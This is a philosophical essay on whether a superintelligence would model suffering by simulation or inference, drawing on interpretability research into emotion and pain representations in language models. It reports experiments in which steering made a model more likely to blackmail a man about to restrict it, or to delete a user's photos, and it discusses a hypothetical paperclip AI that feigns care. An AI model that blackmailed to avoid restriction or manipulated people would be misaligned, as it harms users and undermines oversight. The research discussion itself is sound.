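The Encyclopedia raises a different doubt, about whether the conclusion matters for mindreading in practice. An observer might use a theory of people's internal states to explain and predict what they do, without thinking of those states as belonging to an "I". Gordon's own recent work suggests that prediction often doesn't involve representing mental states. He now says that people usually explain an action by a fact about the world. For example, they explain that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, and they bring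 in her beliefs only when the facts don't explain what she did. He thinks they do this by simulating, but a theorist could give the same explanation.

An observer who can't put himself in anyone's place might still have an excellent theory of what injuries do to people. He predicts that a woman who has injured her hand will gasp, clutch it, look for ice and say that it hurts, and he calls the internal state that causes this behaviour "pain". If Gordon is right, the observer has only found a hidden cause of her behaviour and hasn't attributed pain to her. A functionalist would say that he has attributed pain to her, because the hidden cause is her pain. Gordon and the functionalist agree about everything the observer can predict, so testing his predictions wouldn't show which of them is right.

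## Which route a superintelligence would take to model suffering

An observer who predicts pain from a theory and never imagines being anyone else sounds more like a machine than a person. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would need to predict suffering for many purposes, from treating patients to winning negotiations. The debate about human mindreading suggests an argument that it would do so by inference:

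1. A system can simulate pain only if it has a mechanism that produces pain in itself, which it can then reuse.
2. A superintelligence would probably have no such mechanism.
3. Even if it had one, simulating would mislead it about anyone who reacts differently from itself, and it would differ from people and animals in most respects.
4. Simulating saves effort only for a creature that already has the mechanism.
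5. So a superintelligence would most plausibly model suffering by inference.

The first premise follows from the combined definition of simulation. The others are claims about what is likely, and someone could deliberately build a pain mechanism into a machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, defended much the same conclusion in his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*. He thinks people predict one another by making their own brain behave like the other person's, because a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch in a lifetime, but everyone already has a similar one. An AI could instead treat another mind as one more hypothesis about the world, and it would have no reason to risk confusing that mind's states with its own.

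Yudkowsky imagined a system with explicit goals and parts that it could rearrange at will. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn to predict huge amounts of human text before further training turns them into assistants. No engineer decided how they would represent feelings. They may have picked up reusable emotion-like states from the text, and researchers have begun to look for such states.

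### Whether language models have anything to reuse

A program predicts text better if it tracks what the people in the text feel, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such tracking in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions and recorded the network's activity on each story. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern whose strength they could measure in the model's activity on any other text.

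The vectors respond to what a text means. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol, said the pain was gone and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was stronger when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The vectors also affect behaviour. Steering an early version of the model by artificially strengthening the "desperate" vector while it wrote made it more likely to blackmail a man who was about to restrict it.

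In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other party's. Both sets worked the same way whether the speaker was the user, a character called Person 1 or the Assistant (the character the model plays when it answers people), so the vectors don't belong to the model in any special way.

This looks like reuse, but simulationists expect reuse to run from one's own states to other people's, and here it seems to run the other way. The model seems to have acquired most of its emotion vectors while learning to predict what other people write, and only later to have applied them to the Assistant. If either use is secondary, it is the use for the model's own character. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, suggests that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about what characters feel. An actor has to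 keep track of his character's pain without being in pain himself. On this reading, the model has something like a folk theory of emotion, and any fear-like state it builds from that theory resembles the super-reasoner's.

Williams doesn't rule out that language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure, whether or not they are conscious, but he argues that nobody has yet shown that they do. People sometimes act to change their own internal states. For example, a person with a headache will take a painkiller, which changes the pain and not its cause. None of the three teams whose work Williams examines, including Sofroniew and colleagues, tested whether models do this.

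Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, did test this, and they looked for pain in particular. They use the word broadly, to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They took 25 models whose inner workings are open to inspection and compared the models' activity on 100 sentences about pain with their activity on 100 others, which described such things as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. The difference gave them a "pain axis" for each model. They then measured activity along this axis, and along similar axes for other emotions, just before the model replied in 420 short conversations. The table gives the averages in standard deviations from each model's own mean:

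| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user insults, rejects or pressures the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| The user describes his or her own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

The pain axis fell below the neutral level when users were suffering, whereas it should have risen if the models mirrored users' pain. Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm or a kidney stone, had the lowest score of all 21 types, −1.43. The other axes rose, so the models apparently detected that something was wrong, but seemingly without the representation that comes closest to pain of their own.

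These results call for caution, partly because the hostile conversations differ from the sad ones in content as well as in who gets hurt. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the pain axis rose only about half as far above the neutral level, so the target matters but may not explain the whole rise. When they swapped the roles of the user and the Assistant, the pattern followed the user, who was now about to speak. The axis may therefore represent the pain of whoever speaks next, which would fit the present-speaker vectors in Claude.

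The method also removes much of what pain has in common with other bad states. The directions for pain and negative emotion have a similarity of 0.77 when measured against neutral sentences alone (1 would mean identical), but only 0.21 with the method behind the table. A simulationist could therefore cite the rise in fear and sadness as evidence that the models share the user's distress, though not the specific pain. But a model that was only thinking about someone's distress might show the same rise.

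It is also doubtful that the pain axis functions as pain. The researchers steered a model with it and offered the model a choice between a button that would relieve its pain and one that did nothing. The model chose relief in 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering. They suggest that the state may resemble the despair of animals that have learned they can't escape. They also cite a study by Berg and Kaiser in which models removed a more general negative state when given a tool to do so.

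So the second premise is fairly safe for bodily pain and less safe for distress. It may also become less safe if designers want to make it false. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether simple artificial networks can develop patterns like those of mirror neurons, and whether these could help make AI systems behave ethically.

### Differences between the machine and the sufferer

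Suppose that the pain axis is a pain-like state and that a future system could consult it to judge people's pain. By the likeness principle, this would work only where the system's pain resembled theirs. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the axis, the outputs of all 25 models shifted from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless or a failure, and hardly mentioned the body. The state would then resemble humiliation more than bodily pain, so it would be a poor guide to how a burn feels.

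The third premise is weaker for kinds of suffering that people write about at length. A network trained on thousands of descriptions of grief might learn a state that resembles human grief well enough to be a useful guide. The premise is strongest for creatures that have left no texts. To judge whether an octopus is in pain, a superintelligence would have to rely on what it knew about octopuses, because its own reaction would be as likely to mislead it as ours is.

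A superintelligence could also correct its simulations, as people do when they learn that a patient has an unusual nerve disease. But if it knew enough to correct a simulation of an octopus, it would have little need to run one.

### What each route would cost

Simulation saves people from storing general information about one another because they can use their own minds to model other people's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "we just do the ticking for them". A system trained on medical textbooks, novels and millions of complaints about back pain has already stored this information because it needed it to predict the text, whereas simulating pain would require an additional mechanism.

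However, a language model can do something that looks a lot like high-level simulation. It can write the sufferer as a character, put her in a situation and see what she says. This may take less computation than reasoning through everything the model knows about injuries, and it resembles simulation in that the model takes up a point of view and lets the process run. But the process runs on information about how people talk and behave. If that counts as simulation, it is simulation without resonance, unless something in the model also comes to resemble the character's pain. The fourth premise still holds in a modified form. Playing a character may save a machine effort, but only because it has already learned a great deal about people.

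### Machines that already judge pain

Computer programs already judge pain from faces. Developers want them mainly for patients who can't report their own pain. *ReFace* (2026) lists the signs these programs can use, including a lowered brow, closed eyes, a wrinkled nose and parted lips.

*Pain in 3D* (2025) compares about a dozen methods on a standard set of videos of people with shoulder pain. Their AUROC scores range from 0.80 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher pain rating to a randomly chosen painful image or clip than to a randomly chosen painless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their F1 scores are much lower, between 0.48 and 0.59. F1 combines the share of painful cases that a method finds with the share of its "pain" verdicts that are correct.

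Both results can be true of the same program because most of the footage shows no pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of images show pain, and that a program detects 60% of those but also reports pain in 5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 images, it will label 105 as showing pain, 60 correctly and 45 wrongly. Only 57% of its pain labels are then correct, and its F1 score is 0.59, even though it mislabels only 5% of the images without pain.

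These scores also measure less than they seem to. Human coders labelled the pain in the shoulder videos by recording facial movements, so a perfect program would recognize every grimace but might still miss severe pain in someone who doesn't show it. The BioVid dataset avoids this by labelling clips according to the temperature of a device on the participant's skin. According to *OpenAHBU* (2026), the researchers first found the temperature at which each person began to feel pain and the highest they could tolerate. These became levels 1 and 4, with two evenly spaced levels in between. A program that ranks these clips correctly has detected something about the cause of the pain, but still not how much it hurt at that moment.

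As far as anyone knows, nothing in these programs resembles pain, so they are good evidence that a system can detect expressions of pain without resonance. It is more doubtful that they attribute pain, because a program that processes only faces contains one small part of the folk theory and leaves out, for example, that pain makes people look for ice and that an anaesthetic stops it.

In the 25 language models that Tagliabue and colleagues examined, the pain axis separated sentences about other people's pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, although the response was weaker than for pain described in the first person. Tagliabue and colleagues also tested sentences about injuries in which the victim felt nothing. These scored lower than painful injuries in every model, and the models tended to complete them with "nothing" rather than "pain". The models could therefore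 mostly handle the exception for numbness, but "pain" was still about 50 times as likely as after an ordinary control sentence.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that activity in another language model separated pain from pleasure perfectly from almost the first stage of processing, while a method based only on which words occurred scored about 0.74. These results show that the models have enough information to attribute pain from a description. They don't show how closely a model's estimate of the pain of a sprained ankle would match the patient's own. Matching the patient's estimate is harder, and people who feel no pain sometimes fail at it.

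### Emulating the sufferer

A superintelligence could also find out how someone would react by emulating her brain step by step. If the emulation were detailed enough, the superintelligence could shut a virtual door on the emulated person's finger and observe her reaction. Yudkowsky suggests something close to this, that an AI could create a separate "mind-instance", perhaps one that ran on different algorithms from its own.

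This route deals well with differences between minds. An emulation of Lewis's madman would snap its fingers after exercise because it would have his peculiar wiring, even if the superintelligence had no theory of madmen. But emulation isn't simulation as simulationists understand it, because the superintelligence wouldn't be reusing a pain mechanism of its own.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger of studying minds by simulating them. A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious. An AI trying to understand human psychology could create trillions of such minds, expose them to different situations, study their reactions and destroy them when they were no longer useful. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". If the simulated minds could suffer, studying suffering more carefully in this way would create more of it.

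The suffering would be the emulation's, not the superintelligence's. A computer that runs an emulation in pain needn't be in pain itself, just as a hospital isn't in pain when its patients are. The superintelligence would learn about the pain from outside, by watching the emulation snatch its hand away or by reading the state of its virtual nerves. It would have to infer that the original woman would react in the same way. It could connect the emulation's pain system to its own decision-making so that the pain disturbed it too, but it would then have acquired the kind of mechanism that, according to the second premise, it probably lacks.

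How much detail an emulation needs before it can suffer depends on what consciousness is. A table of the odds that a woman will gasp or fetch ice can't suffer. If functionalists are right, a working copy of every neuron in her brain probably can, but others would say that no computer program can. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that developers look for a test that never classifies a model as harmless if it might be a person, even if it also rejects many harmless ones.

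In language models, the boundary between the system and what it models is already unclear. Williams discusses the view that any mental states in these systems belong to the characters they produce. He leans towards thinking that the models are only playing roles, because they seem to control each character through a compact internal representation of it, as an actor keeps a part in mind, and human personalities don't appear to work that way. Tagliabue and colleagues mention an argument that even the user a model represents while predicting a conversation could have interests that count morally. If this is right, a system might create a being that suffers just by predicting what a suffering person would say next.

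A superintelligence would rarely need a full emulation of a person's brain to predict their pain. Emulation would require detailed data about that brain, and for most injuries a simple inference would give the same answer with far less computation. There would be more reason to use emulation for questions that no general theory can answer, such as how a particular person would cope with years of an illness that no one has had before.

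### From attribution to concern

If inference is enough to attribute pain, a superintelligence could understand suffering without being moved to reduce it, since a torturer can use a correct judgment that someone is in pain just as a doctor can. People who hope that such understanding would lead a superintelligence to reduce suffering therefore need a further argument.

Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy, by which he means predicting people by imitating their states, from sympathy, which makes one person hurt when another does. He thinks evolution got from empathy to sympathy easily because the mirroring was already in place. Sympathy would not be a short step for a system that predicts by inference. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has to deal with people to get them. It would model their reactions accurately, including their pain, as someone learns which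 levers to pull on a complicated machine, and it might display a smile if that helped.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols also separates concern from mindreading in human beings. In a 2001 paper, he argued that people have a concern mechanism that turns the judgment that someone is in distress into a motive to help. This mechanism doesn't require much mindreading, since toddlers comfort people years before they can pass a false-belief task. Skilled mindreading doesn't guarantee concern either, since people with psychopathy can do well on tests of reasoning about minds and still not care. On this account, a superintelligence that attributed pain to someone would not necessarily have a mechanism that turned that judgment into a motive to help.

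Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that something like concern can arise by accident in any system that learns to predict how good or bad situations will be for it. The system needs internal codes for situations, and the code for "I am hurt" will probably be similar to the code for "she is hurt". If the system generalizes smoothly from one to the other, it will treat her injury as bad too.

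Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that any such effect would soon disappear. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both goes on liking one because he likes the other. A brain that can tell them apart will learn separate values for them, and "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" are even easier to tell apart because only the first hurts. Byrnes accepts that people often simulate what others feel, but thinks they can do so with any motive or none. One reader of his essay, for example, says that when he comes from behind to win a strategy game, he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay and chuckles.

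Byrnes seems to be right about a system that learns only from what happens to itself. His argument also shows that feedback could preserve the effect if it made other people's suffering matter to the system. Evolution may have given humans such feedback, and developers try to give it to their assistants. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight test conversations to separate the user's emotions from the Assistant's. The "loving" vector rose just before every reply, whether the user was frightened, bored or angry with the model. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) notes that human judges rate language models' replies as highly empathetic. But a person can recognize distress without offering support, so the two abilities may need separate training. A caring manner can also do harm. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "loving" vector, the model encouraged a user who believed that their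 paintings predicted the future.

Giving a machine pain of its own might not make it kinder either. Tagliabue and colleagues asked a specially trained version of Qwen 2.5, a language model, to choose between a button that deleted a user's family photos and one that turned on a lamp. Without steering, it never deleted the photos, but it did so in 83% of trials when they steered it with the pain axis. It chose to delete itself just as readily. When they asked which button was better and which was worse, it often named the harmful one both times, so they don't conclude that it wanted to do harm. Steering may have disrupted its choices. Still, a human observer overwhelmed by distress also tends to become less helpful, and the experiment gives no evidence that a machine in a pain-like state would try to spare others from one.

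A moral realist, who holds that some things are bad whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that the paperclip maker doesn't really understand pain. On this view, the badness of pain is part of how it feels, so an observer who only knows what pain does misses the most important fact about it. A superintelligence that grasped the feeling would see that it was bad, no matter whose it was. It might even grasp the feeling by inference, since Alonso concedes that a being with a good enough theory of mind could represent experiences without simulating them.

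Human torturers are a difficulty for the realist's claim that fully understanding pain leads to concern. Nearly all of them have been in pain, so they know what it is like, and this makes them better at their work. The realist can answer that a torturer doesn't fully take in that his victim's pain is like his own, which may be true of some torturers. But if nobody counts as fully understanding pain until he is moved by it, the realist's claim is true by definition, and we can't use it to work out what a superintelligence that predicted pain perfectly would do.

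Other realists appeal to reason rather than feeling. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a person who recognizes that she is only one person among others, all equally real, has to accept that their pain gives her a reason to act, just as her own does. He thought that recognizing this reason could move her to help without any prior sympathy. If Nagel is right, a superintelligence might come to care about suffering by reasoning well. Followers of Hume deny that reasoning alone can move anyone who doesn't already want something. Bostrom likewise thinks that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

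Nagel's argument is especially hard to apply to machines because it starts from a person's reason to avoid her own pain and extends that reason to other people's pain. A superintelligence that had never been in pain would have no such reason to extend. It could start from something else it wanted to avoid, such as failing at its tasks, and reason that other agents' failures matter too. But it might then care about whether people got what they wanted and not about whether they were in pain.

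Humans are poor test cases for whether moral knowledge can motivate without feeling, because almost everyone who has acted on a moral judgment could also feel something for others. Even people who have never felt pain can be upset by someone else's distress. A better test would be a machine that judged suffering accurately, had no state resembling it and had not been trained to be kind. Researchers could run this test on a system far too weak to be dangerous.
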